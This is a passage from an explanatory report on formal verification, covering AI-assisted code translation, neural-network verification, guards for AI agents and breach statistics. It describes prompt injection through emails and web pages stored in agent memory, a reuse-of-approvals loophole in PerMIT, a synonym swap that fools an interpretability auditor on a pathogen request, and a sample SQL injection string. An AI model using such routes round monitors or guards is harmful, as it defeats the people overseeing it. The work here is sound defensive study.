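Intel also tried the tool on something much larger, a command-line program built on libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. The tool turned about 112,000 lines of C into 116,000 lines of Rust with no unsafe code, translating about 4,600 pieces at 55 cents each, or roughly $2,500 in total. The result compiled, but many commands crashed immediately. In one place the Rust code compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents, and in others the model had left functions as empty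 stubs. A developer working with an AI agent needed eight hours and $6.50 of computing to get the official benchmark script running and make one command, git blame, produce exactly the right output on Git's own code.

Memory safety was therefore the easy part, because the compiler enforced it and the model could retry until the code compiled. Intel had deliberately left out the project's tests during translation, so there was no similar check for correct behaviour. Eight hours is a short time for translating a program of this size, but a passing benchmark and one working command are weak evidence that the rest of those 116,000 lines behave correctly.

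Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, told a security conference that evidence of equivalence is "harder still" to produce than the translation. DARPA has to persuade teams to abandon code they trust, and many old programs have poor tests. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes one attempt to provide stronger evidence. Its CLEAR tool starts from a formal definition of LLVM's intermediate language, into which compilers can translate both C and Rust. The two programs can then be compared in that language, without separate formal definitions of C and Rust. Galois says that CLEAR will formally verify equivalence even for concurrent programs, but also calls it a testing tool that compares execution traces. Comparing traces proves equivalence only if the comparison covers every possible run.

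### Translations that passed their own checks

In a study published in November 2026, Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that translate C to Rust with language models. The study shows how much a system's reported success rate can differ from the share of its translations that are equivalent to the original C. Only one system's developers had tested their check by giving it translations they knew to be wrong. Eleven systems came with C and Rust code that others could run, and Hassnain ran both versions of each program on new inputs.

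All eleven systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 gave wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. In one translation of the Unix command tail, a request for the last three bytes of a file returned the last three lines. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the checks had never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would reveal the fault.

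One of the checks used a formal tool, the model checker Kani, which examines every input up to some limit. The system VERT translated a C function that returns n(2n − 1) into Rust that added up the first n odd numbers, which gives n². For n = 3, the Rust returned 9 instead of 15. VERT's records show that the translation passed Kani. But the check ran the Rust with n = 12 and allowed the C only n = 0 or n = 1, so Kani never reached the comparison. Correcting the 12 would not have been enough, because the two formulas agree at 0 and 1. Kani had passed 21 faulty translations in this way. As with the emptied CompCert theorems, the tool worked properly, but nobody had checked what it was proving.

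The error rates varied widely. Hassnain found defects in 48 of 305 functions from VERT but only 6 of 286 from another system, FLOURINE. These are minimum figures because the new tests miss some bugs. When Hassnain planted bugs to measure the tests, they caught between 20% and 91%, depending on the system. But older models such as GPT-4o produced some of the translations, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes.

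### The Great Refactor and the port of Bun

Some proposals accept tested translations and aim to translate large amounts of code. *The Great Refactor*, by Bradley and Sastry, proposes that the US government spend $100 million on translating 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. The work would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and a history of serious vulnerabilities.

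That budget allows $1 a line. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite a billion lines by hand, or $1,000 a line. Intel's translation of the libgit2 program cost about 2 cents a line in model fees, so $1 would easily pay for a first draft. Most of the money would have to go to testing, review and persuading maintainers to accept the new code. The plan offers memory safety but no proof that each new library behaves like the old one.

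A large port of this kind has already reached users. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and has 22 million downloads a month, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its developers moved 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. Each change went through two AI reviews for errors. The developers relied on tests to check the result and didn't prove it equivalent to the Zig version. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the port's success.

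Willison (2026) found independent evidence that people are using the Rust version of Bun. In July he searched the installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, and found the names of 563 Rust source files. He concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices. Users would probably have noticed any serious faults in common tasks. But attackers look for uncommon inputs, and ordinary use provides little evidence about how Bun handles those.

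### Moving applications to Lean

*Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, October 2026) combines a tested translation with proofs. Agents first port a program from C, C++, Go or Rust into Lean. Other agents then rewrite parts of the Lean version to make it faster, and must prove that each new function equals the one it replaces.

Testing guides the port. Three agents translate the program separately, using different strategies, and further agents look for inputs on which the three versions disagree. Software then picks the version closest to the original, and repair agents fix the remaining differences. Across 40 programs, the largest with about 1.5 million lines, the ports passed 87.68% of the hidden tests that the originals passed. A single agent's ports passed 68.17%. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from nine programs for which the single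 agent's port passed none of the tests. Most of the rest came from rarely documented behaviour, such as unusual combinations of options, malformed inputs and the exact wording of error messages.

The optimising agents worked on 17 of the ports and proved 92 rewrites. One ported function, for example, removed duplicates from a list by filtering the whole list after every insertion, which takes about n² steps for n items. The agent's version goes through the list once, keeping the items it has seen in a hash table, and takes about n steps. The agent proved that both functions return the same list for every input, so it can't have gained speed by mishandling rare cases.

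The proofs show that the fast Lean version behaves the same as the slow Lean version, but only tests check that the slow version matches the original program. If the slow version had wrongly treated "File" and "file" as duplicates, the proof would have required the fast version to make the same mistake. The proofs also leave out functions that read files or use the network, because Lean has no definition of what those operations do, and they don't cover concurrency.

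These ports aren't ready to replace the originals. A program that fails an eighth of the tests its predecessor passed would cause problems in most organisations. Even after the rewrites, the typical Lean application ran at 0.16 times the original's speed. Ye and colleagues suggest a shorter route for Rust programs, in which an agent would optimise the Rust itself, translate the old and new versions into Lean with Aeneas, and prove the translations equal. The program would keep Rust's speed, but users would have to trust Aeneas.

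### What happens to a proof when something changes

A verified program also has to stay verified as its developers change it. The number of proofs a change breaks depends mostly on whether the change affects what other code relies on. Suppose a programmer speeds up the copy function by moving eight bytes at a time. The loop needs a new invariant, but the precondition and postcondition stay the same, so every proof about a caller still holds. If the faster version works only when n is a multiple of eight, the precondition changes and every caller needs a new proof.

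Proofs can also stop working even when the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes a case at AdaCore, which develops tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. SPARK programmers write specifications and hints in the code, and automatic solvers search for the proof each time someone runs the tool. Ochem had proved some code for moving data between buffers seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest solvers search differently and no longer found every proof.

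Ochem had put off the repair for years because it would take several days. In 2026 he gave an AI agent the code, his old blog post about it and a few general hints. The agent repaired the proof in about an hour, mostly spent running the solvers. It then simplified the proof so that the time limit for each check could drop from 600 seconds to 120. AdaCore sells these tools, and this was one small piece of code that already contained most of the reasoning, but the result is still encouraging because companies tend to postpone such dull work.

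Lean stores finished proofs, so it doesn't have to search for them again, but its proofs can also break when the language or its libraries change. The tools and libraries that Runtime Verification needed for one project each required a different version of Lean, so the company couldn't combine them until their maintainers agreed on a common version. It also had to fix a clash between two libraries that used the same name for different lemmas.

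An old proof doesn't become false when a new checker rejects it, so its owner can keep using the old checker with the old code. But this is a poor long-term plan. After Lean's developers fixed the kernel bugs described in the last section, careful users had reason to recheck their proofs with the new version, which they can do only if the proofs still work with it.

### Getting the replacement installed

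Verified software can't protect a computer that still runs the old version, and old versions stay in use for a long time. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read memory from servers running OpenSSL, became public in April 2014. Almost three years later, the search engine Shodan still found about 200,000 vulnerable systems on the internet. In both cases the owners only had to install a free update that worked the same way as the old version. They would probably be slower to adopt a replacement that behaves differently.

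Developers can replace a program more easily one part at a time. Okhravi and colleagues require translated libraries to keep the function names and data formats of the C originals, so that the programs that call them don't have to change. The wrapper that provides this compatibility needs some unsafe Rust, which reduces the benefit until the calling programs move to Rust too. Differences in coding style can also be an obstacle, as they were when Firefox adopted HACL*, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

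The port of Bun spread quickly because Anthropic controls both Bun and Claude Code, and could ship the new version inside a program that people already used. Browser makers and cloud companies have similar control over their own software. But the maker of a cheap router or camera may have stopped issuing updates, or gone out of business, while thousands of its devices remain online.

Some software can't be changed after manufacture. In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, an attack on the code that starts an iPhone. The bug it exploited was a memory error, which a proof of memory safety would have ruled out. But that code is in read-only memory on the chip, so Apple could not fix the phones it had already sold, from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. For code like this, a proof is useful only before manufacture.

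Other devices can be updated, but only with effort. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a security update for about 465,000 pacemakers. Each patient had to visit a clinic, where staff installed the update in about three minutes while the pacemaker ran in a backup mode. Doctors and patients had to weigh the small chance that the update would fail against the chance of an attack.

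Regulated industries also have to show that new software is safe before they use it. In aviation, the standard DO-178C requires developers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A rewrite in another language breaks those links, so developers must produce much of the evidence again. A supplement, DO-333, lets proofs replace some tests, which could make verified code easier to certify. Compilers and other tools may need approval too. Wallach's talk listed several vendors with Rust compilers qualified for cars, but only plans to qualify them for aircraft, railways and spacecraft.

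The FDA generally doesn't require a new application for a change to a medical device that only strengthens security and has no other effect on the device. A manufacturer that completely rewrote a device's software would struggle to qualify, because it would have to show that nothing else had changed. An equivalence proof is well suited to showing this, provided that the theorem covers timing as well as outputs, since a pacemaker that gives the right pulse too late has failed.

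In industrial control, the safety standard IEC 61508 requires an analysis of how each change affects safety, followed by new checks of the affected parts. Operators often wait for a planned shutdown to install anything, since stopping a plant is expensive and a faulty update could stop it for longer. They may also keep their controllers for decades, so they are most likely to get a verified replacement when they next buy equipment. Until then, they have to protect the old software by limiting who can connect to it.

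## What can be proved about systems with machine-learning components?

Much new software contains a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by a programmer. A proof about such a system can cover the code that runs the network, the network's outputs, or the surrounding software that controls what effects those outputs can have.

### The code that runs a model

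A trained network is a file of numbers called parameters. A separate program loads the file and combines the parameters with the input by multiplying and adding. That program is ordinary software, so the methods in the earlier sections apply to it.

Multiplying two tables of numbers has a short specification, but rounding complicates it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Starting from 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 therefore gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fast programs add numbers in whatever order suits the hardware, so the specification has to allow a range of results.

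Even a complete proof of this program would not show that the network's answers are accurate, because the program could run the network exactly as specified while the network misidentified every pedestrian.

### Local robustness, with a two-neuron example

Most proofs about a network's answers concern local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the answer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define it for an input x₀ whose correct class is c. If f_c(x) is the network's score for class c, the property is:

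```
for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and every class j other than c:
    f_c(x) > f_j(x)
```

The distance ‖x − x₀‖ is usually the largest change to any single number in the input. For an image whose pixels have brightness levels from 0 to 255, ε = 1/255 lets every pixel change by one level.

Testing can't cover all these inputs, so programs called neural-network verifiers calculate limits on the scores instead. This method is called bound propagation. A small network shows how it works. It uses the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0:

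```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
y  = h1 + h2          // answer "stop" if y is at most 2.5
```

At x₀ = (0, 0), y is 0 and the answer is "stop". With ε = 1, x1 and x2 can each range from −1 to 1. The network is robust if y never exceeds 2.5.

The method that needs the least computation calculates an interval for each value in the network. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound on y is too loose to prove the property because the method bounds h1 and h2 separately. They can't both be 2, since h1 = 2 requires x2 = 1 and h2 = 2 requires x2 = −1.

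A better method replaces ReLU with a straight line above it. For any z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives:

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The two x2 terms cancel, which lowers the limit from 4 to 3, but that is still above 2.5. The verifier now has to split the problem by whether each neuron is on (its input is positive) or off.

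| h1 | h2 | y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2·x1 | 2 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Off | On | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The score never exceeds 2, so the network is robust. Two neurons gave four cases, and each additional neuron can double that number. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes this exponential growth to the neurons' either-or choices, since the rest of such a network is linear arithmetic. Good verifiers use bounds to discard many cases at once.

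### Exact verification is NP-complete

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a verifier that splits neurons only when necessary. The paper also showed that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin note. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Solving a puzzle means deciding whether some assignment of true or false to its variables satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. Further neurons add up the clauses and force each input to be 0 or 1. An input that makes every clause true then breaks the property, so a fast exact verifier would solve every such puzzle quickly.

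A single input that anyone can run through the network is enough to show that it isn't robust, but a proof that it is robust may have to be enormous. Most computer scientists believe that in problems of this kind, some true statements have no short proof in any system of logic. If they are right, no AI can find a short proof of those statements, however capable it is. This limit concerns the worst case, though, and many real networks are much easier to verify.

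### The networks that verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 verifiers performed in this annual competition. Each had to prove a property of a neural network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with splitting, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track.

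| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved by the winner | Refuted by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft-collision networks (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| Image classifier VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

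Developers of the largest commercial language models mostly don't disclose how large the models are. Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG16.

Parameter count alone is a misleading measure of difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved every question about it, though some allowed only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but they use attention, the mechanism in language models that multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The transformer questions also exclude images that simple methods could decide, so 123 out of 200 is not a success rate for typical images.

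Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. This result needs independent confirmation, because ACT finished tenth overall and the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not expose false proofs, since they removed images with known counterexamples. VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check, although the organisers want this eventually, so users have to trust the whole verifier, as they would a compiler. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, so a proof may not hold for a network that rounds its results.

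AI has made verifiers easier to build. Two people built Vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, over two months using Claude Code, and the organisers did not penalise it for any wrong answers.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin nearly halved a verifier's peak memory by dividing its calculations between two graphics processors, but on a deeper network the verifier's bounds became looser by several hundred units. Dividing only the stored parameters reduced peak memory by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged.

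Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the network's classifications of 66.0% of the photographs were both correct and robust to changes of 2/255. For a similar network and changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photographs correctly.

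For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". The paper analyses one layer at a time, mainly in GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies limits on attention in the first two layers of the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters.

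### Nobody can define a pedestrian

A faster verifier would still need a formal specification to check the network against. The owner of a self-driving car might want a guarantee that whenever the camera image shows a pedestrian, the network reports one. To state this formally, someone has to define which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and engineers train networks for this task because they can't write that definition.

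Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled. It covers tiny changes to that image, but not the same pedestrian crouching or carrying an umbrella. A useless network can also satisfy it, since one that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust around every picture of an empty road.

One set of VNN-COMP questions uses a second network, a generator, to define the possible input pictures. The generator draws a road scene from five numbers, one of which is the distance to the car ahead, and the network being tested estimates that distance from the picture. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator across ranges of the five numbers. The winner proved this in 8 of 21 cases and refuted it in 12. The results apply only to scenes the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these match what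 a real camera records.

Models that take text as input are even harder to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that proofs about all inputs are feasible only if the set of inputs can be described by rules, such as a grammar. Without such rules, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try every text. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^47 ten-word texts.

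Researchers work around this with VNN-COMP's sentence classifiers, one of which detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. They reword each question in many ways, use a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains the results. A verifier then checks whether a small network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The winning verifier refuted 61% of these properties. However, a point in the box may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may land outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

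Harmful instructions can't be defined by such a box, because the same words can be harmful or not depending on who uses them. A nurse and a poisoner might both ask how much of a drug is fatal. Researchers might hope instead to define harm by what happens inside the model. Ladner and Althoff tested a common method that uses a simpler stand-in network whose active features have readable labels. For a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features concerned pathogens. After they replaced words with synonyms, the strongest ones concerned workplace culture, so an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. Even after they retrained the stand-in for one layer of GPT-2, they could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive such changes.

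### ACAS Xu, where a specification existed

ACAS Xu advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its prototype networks are the best-known case in which people could state what a network should do. There are 45 networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance and direction, the angle between the two courses, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, such as "clear of conflict" or "strong left", and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

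These inputs are physical quantities, so engineers could write rules about them. One rule is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast. The networks also replaced a large table of advice that engineers had already calculated, so they knew roughly what the answers should be.

When Katz and colleagues first checked these rules, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Some of the counterexamples may not indicate a fault, because the competition applies four of the rules to every network, though some of those four were originally meant for only some of the networks.

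The rules cover only the advice, so to prove that two aircraft never collide, engineers would also need a formal description of the sensors, the delay before the aircraft responds, and what the other pilot might do.

### Checking each action

A verified component can limit what a model does even if nothing has been proved about the model. The engineers who used seL4 to confine a helicopter's Linux system took this approach. Two papers from October 2026 apply it to AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a payment service or an email program.

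Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, adapt Necula's proof-carrying code. The agent runs inside a program called the Airlock, which controls all its tools. Each action takes four steps:

1. The agent requests a tool call and attaches a proof.
2. The Airlock works out what the proof must establish, using the contract, a description of the tool and what the agent is allowed to see.
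3. A small checker accepts or rejects the proof.
4. The Airlock carries out the call if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise it returns an error, and the agent can try again.

Their example is a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a family's trip. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels with a rating of at least 7, and allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate. If the agent has committed €900 and tries to book a room for €1,200, the booking fails because the agent would have to prove that 2,100 is at most 2,000. If a malicious email persuades the agent to send the passport elsewhere, that call also fails, even though the Airlock cannot recognise the trick.

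Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's rules hold for any agent, including a hostile one, and checked the proof in Lean. The guarantee depends on the Airlock, the checker and the descriptions of the tools. An ordinary program could enforce the three travel rules by comparing a few values, but proofs become useful when it is hard to tell whether an action is safe. For example, a car's contract could forbid collisions without listing every situation in which braking or steering might cause one, and the car's AI would have to prove each manoeuvre safe.

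*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects an agent's long-term memory. An attacker can hide an instruction in a web page, and the agent can store that instruction and obey it weeks later. The agent that uses the tools therefore can't read stored text from outside sources. It receives only a label that stands for the text, while a second model without tools does the searching. Before outside text can reach a sensitive tool, a confirmation screen shows the exact text and its source, and a person or another model approves or rejects it.

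One theorem is that every value reaching a sensitive tool either was typed by the user or passed this confirmation for that tool. A second compares two runs, like the confidentiality property in the first section. If the user's input and the confirmation screens are the same in both, the agent behaves the same way, whatever the hidden text contains. Jiang and colleagues checked both theorems in Lean for a single user. No attacks succeeded in their test with models making the confirmations, but that result depends on the models' judgement, and no theorem guarantees it.

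### What such limits cannot judge

A rule can only use facts that the system records. Whether a hotel suits a family is a matter of judgement, so the travel contract uses a language model to rate hotels from photographs and reviews, and the rating counts as correct. If a hotel's owner posts fake photographs and reviews and the model rates the hotel 8, the booking still satisfies the contract. The Airlock also enforces a contract strictly even if it is badly written.

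PerMIT's theorems have the same limit, since they are about where a value came from, not whether it is correct. Approval also covers more than a user might expect, because it isn't tied to a purpose or to the other values in a call. Suppose a user approves a payment of $20 to account A and later one of $5,000 to account B. A payment of $5,000 to account A would then satisfy the first theorem, because the user has approved both values for the payment tool.

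Protecting a list of specific things is also much easier than forbidding harm in general. For example, a contract can stop an agent from sharing a passport with strangers. But a contract that guaranteed the agent's emails never hurt anyone would need a formal model of every reader and of every computer that processes the messages, including any undiscovered bugs.

### Dickson's argument about the physical world

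Some researchers want proofs that AI systems will not cause physical harm. Tegmark and Omohundro want powerful AI to run only as proof-carrying code. In 2024 they joined David Dalrymple and others in proposing "guaranteed safe AI", which consists of a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these plans, argued the same year that they expect too much. His argument is roughly as follows:

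1. Proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the world needs a formal model of the relevant part of it.
2. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which to build such models.
3. Even with complete rules, a prediction needs precise data about the starting state, such as the condition of one patient's body, and people usually can't collect it.
4. Proofs can therefore provide only approximate assurance over short periods, and not guarantees against the AI threats that people fear most.

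Everyone in this dispute accepts that a proof needs a model of the world. Such a model is one of the three parts of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

Omohundro disputes Dickson's claim about missing rules, replying that the known laws of particle physics and gravity cover everything in ordinary human experience and that each branch of engineering has its own tested models and design rules. He is probably right about the basic laws, but they help little here because calculating from them how a drug will affect a patient is far beyond any computer. Engineers use simplified models that work for one purpose, fill in measured values and add safety margins for whatever the models leave out. Such models are good enough for bridges, but biology has few comparable ones. Dickson's claim is therefore too strong about physics but right about the models that a proof could use.

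Omohundro's better reply is that people can design systems to be provably safe, just as programmers can write code with its proof in mind. This also answers part of the objection about data, because a manufacturer can choose a machine's materials, measure its parts and put it behind a barrier. The reply works for locks, chips and factory robots, but not for human bodies, ecosystems or crowds, which nobody designed. A proof that a new piece of DNA is harmless would have to cover such systems.

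Dickson's conclusion rules out certainty, but the guaranteed-safe-AI proposal doesn't always require it. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, calculated from a model that allows for its own uncertainty. That could be very useful, since society accepts similar estimates for aircraft and dams. But the estimate is only as reliable as the model, and an AI trying to cause harm would look for places where the model is wrong. Years of safe operation despite storms and worn parts are weak evidence that a system would withstand such a search, because those hazards aren't directed at its weaknesses.

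Omohundro also expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and cited forecasts that it would prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. The Signal and CompCert projects suggest this was about right. But easier proofs don't supply the missing models of biology or human behaviour, which require experiments.

In reply to critics, Omohundro has described a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He wants software without security holes, sound cryptography, hardware that doesn't leak secrets, and social institutions that resist manipulation. Engineers already have usable formal models for software and cryptography, and partial ones for hardware, where attackers can still exploit physical effects that the models omit. Nobody has a formal model of how to manipulate a person, so a proof that a lock is secure can't rule out an AI persuading an employee to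 open the door.

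## What share of real attacks would verified software prevent?

The benefit of verified software depends on how often attackers get in through a flaw in a program rather than, for example, by persuading an employee to give them access. In the latest data, about three in ten breaches begin with a software flaw. Proofs of memory safety would rule out the flaws behind roughly 7% to 9% of breaches, and proofs against complete specifications would rule out those behind 24% to 31%.

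### How breaches begin

The broadest source is the *2026 DBIR* (2026), the US telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. It covers more than 22,000 breaches, based on reports from police forces, insurers, forensic firms and others. An incident counts as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorised person, so attacks that only knock a website offline don't count.

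| First known step | Share of breaches |
|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in software | 31% |
| Phishing, usually a deceptive email | 16% |
| Abusing passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| Pretexting, where the attacker talks the victim into something | 6% |

A year earlier, credential abuse was the most common first step, at 22% of breaches, and exploited flaws accounted for 20%. The credential abuse figure has since fallen partly because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. Without that change, it would be 16%.

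These shares leave out breaches that began with a mistake, such as an email to the wrong person, or with an employee who misused their access. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts those at about 11% of all breaches, and including them would lower the 31% to about 28%. The sample may also over-represent breaches that exploited software flaws, because Verizon collected data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, which often use one flaw against many organisations. It also excludes breaches that nobody noticed.

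Verizon also reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party. That figure includes break-ins at suppliers and attacks through ordinary flaws in software that the victim had bought and run itself, so it isn't the share of breaches that suppliers caused.

### Which flaws attackers exploit

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It had 1,526 entries in February 2026. *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), from the US nonprofit MITRE, examines 182 recent entries, mostly by type of programming error. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) gives the number of exploited flaws for each common type, and its *2025 On the Cusp* (2025) gives the number for some less common types. Adding up those counts gives the following groups, which are not MITRE's own.

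| Group | Exploited flaws | Share of the 182 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | 40 | 22% |
| Injection of commands or code | 40 | 22% |
| Faulty access control | 30 | 16% |
| Unsafe handling of files and incoming data | 25 | 14% |
| Other types on the two lists | 5 | 3% |
| Types not on the lists, or unclear | 42 | 23% |

A flaw can have more than one type, so the groups may overlap slightly.

The 22% for memory errors is far below a figure that advocates of verification often cite. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* states that memory errors account for 70% of all security vulnerabilities. That share is plausible for large programs in C and C++, but CISA's catalogue also includes web applications in languages that prevent most memory errors. Verizon found that 89% of organisations needed to patch memory flaws that attackers had exploited. This figure counts organisations,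 nearly all of which run at least one affected product.

The mix of flaws that attackers exploit also differs from the mix that people report. Cross-site scripting, which plants code in a web page, ranks first in MITRE's general ranking, based on 39,080 vulnerability records, but tenth among exploited flaws. The top exploited type is operating-system command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. MITRE suggests that attackers prefer flaws that are this useful to them.

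Some attacks are also hard to detect. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious link makes a user's browser send a request the user never intended. The request looks valid to the website, and MITRE's count of exploited flaws includes none of this type. The catalogue covers only flaws with an official identification number. A bug in one company's own website rarely gets a number, so the data probably understate mistakes in in-house software, including faulty access control.

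### Matching attacks to properties

Injection shows that a generic specification can cover more than memory. Suppose a billing site builds a database query from a name that the user types:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE owner = '" + name + "'"
```

For the name Ann, the database returns Ann's invoices. But someone can type this instead of a name:

```
x' OR 'a' = 'a
```

The condition is now true for every row, so the database returns everybody's invoices. This mistake involves no memory error, and a Rust version of the program could contain it too.

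A specification can forbid this without mentioning invoices, by requiring that the database read the query as a single comparison between owner and one piece of text, whatever the user types. The same idea works for any query that should have a fixed structure, and for operating-system commands and web pages once someone has formalised their grammars. It doesn't suit programs whose purpose is to run commands that users type.

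In the next table, "flaws" means the 182 exploited flaws and "first steps" means Verizon's breaches.

| Cause | Property that would stop it | Generic specification? | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | The program touches only memory it may use | Yes, one per language | 22% of flaws |
| Injection | Input never changes the structure of a command | Mostly, one per command language | 22% of flaws |
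| Unsafe files and data | The program opens only permitted files and accepts only permitted kinds of data | Mostly, with a list of what is permitted | 14% of flaws |
| Faulty access control | Every request obeys the policy on who may do what | No, each application needs a policy | 16% of flaws |
| Cryptographic mistakes | Attackers can't read or forge messages | Yes, for standard algorithms and protocols | None on MITRE's lists |
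| Misconfiguration | The settings obey a stated policy | For common rules, such as "no public access" | Part of the 8% of all breaches due to errors |
| Stolen credentials | None in the code, which can't tell the thief from the owner | No | 13% of first steps |
| Deception | None in the code | No | 22% of first steps |
| Malicious suppliers | A component can't do more than its policy allows | For some limits, such as no network access | No separate figure |

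Signal, SymCrypt and HACL*, described earlier, all concern cryptography, but neither MITRE list includes a cryptographic weakness. Some cryptographic flaws may be among the 42 that the lists don't cover, and an attacker who decrypts messages might never be noticed. Still, most attackers get in through ordinary software, where far less has been proved. The strongest reason to verify cryptography is the damage a rare flaw would do, since billions of people rely on the same few algorithms.

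### An estimate of the preventable share

Verizon's and MITRE's figures can be combined into a rough estimate:

```
share of breaches prevented =
    share that begin with an exploited flaw
    × share of exploited flaws that the proof rules out
```

Neither organisation has published this calculation. The first number is 31%. For memory safety, the second is 40 out of 182 flaws, or 22%, and multiplying the two gives just under 7%. If the 42 flaws of other or unclear types were distributed like the rest, the second number would be 40 out of 140, or 29%, and the result would be 9%.

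A wider set of generic proofs would also cover the 40 injection flaws. It could cover another 10 flaws that let attackers reach files outside a permitted folder, and 11 in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data and runs code hidden in them, which would bring the total to 101.

Full functional specifications would add the access policies and everything else on MITRE's lists, for a total of 140. The highest figure includes the remaining 42, on the assumption that these specifications would rule them out too.

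| What the proofs cover | Exploited flaws ruled out | Breaches prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 22–29% | 7–9% |
| All the generic properties above | 55–72% | 17–22% |
| Full functional specifications | 77–100% | 24–31% |

All three rows show the most that verification could do if every program in use had the proof and a correct specification. They don't account for old software that nobody replaces.

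The multiplication is the weakest step because Verizon counts breaches and MITRE counts flaws, and the number of breaches per flaw can range from one to thousands. If the most exploited flaws in a given year were injection flaws, memory safety would prevent fewer breaches than the table shows.

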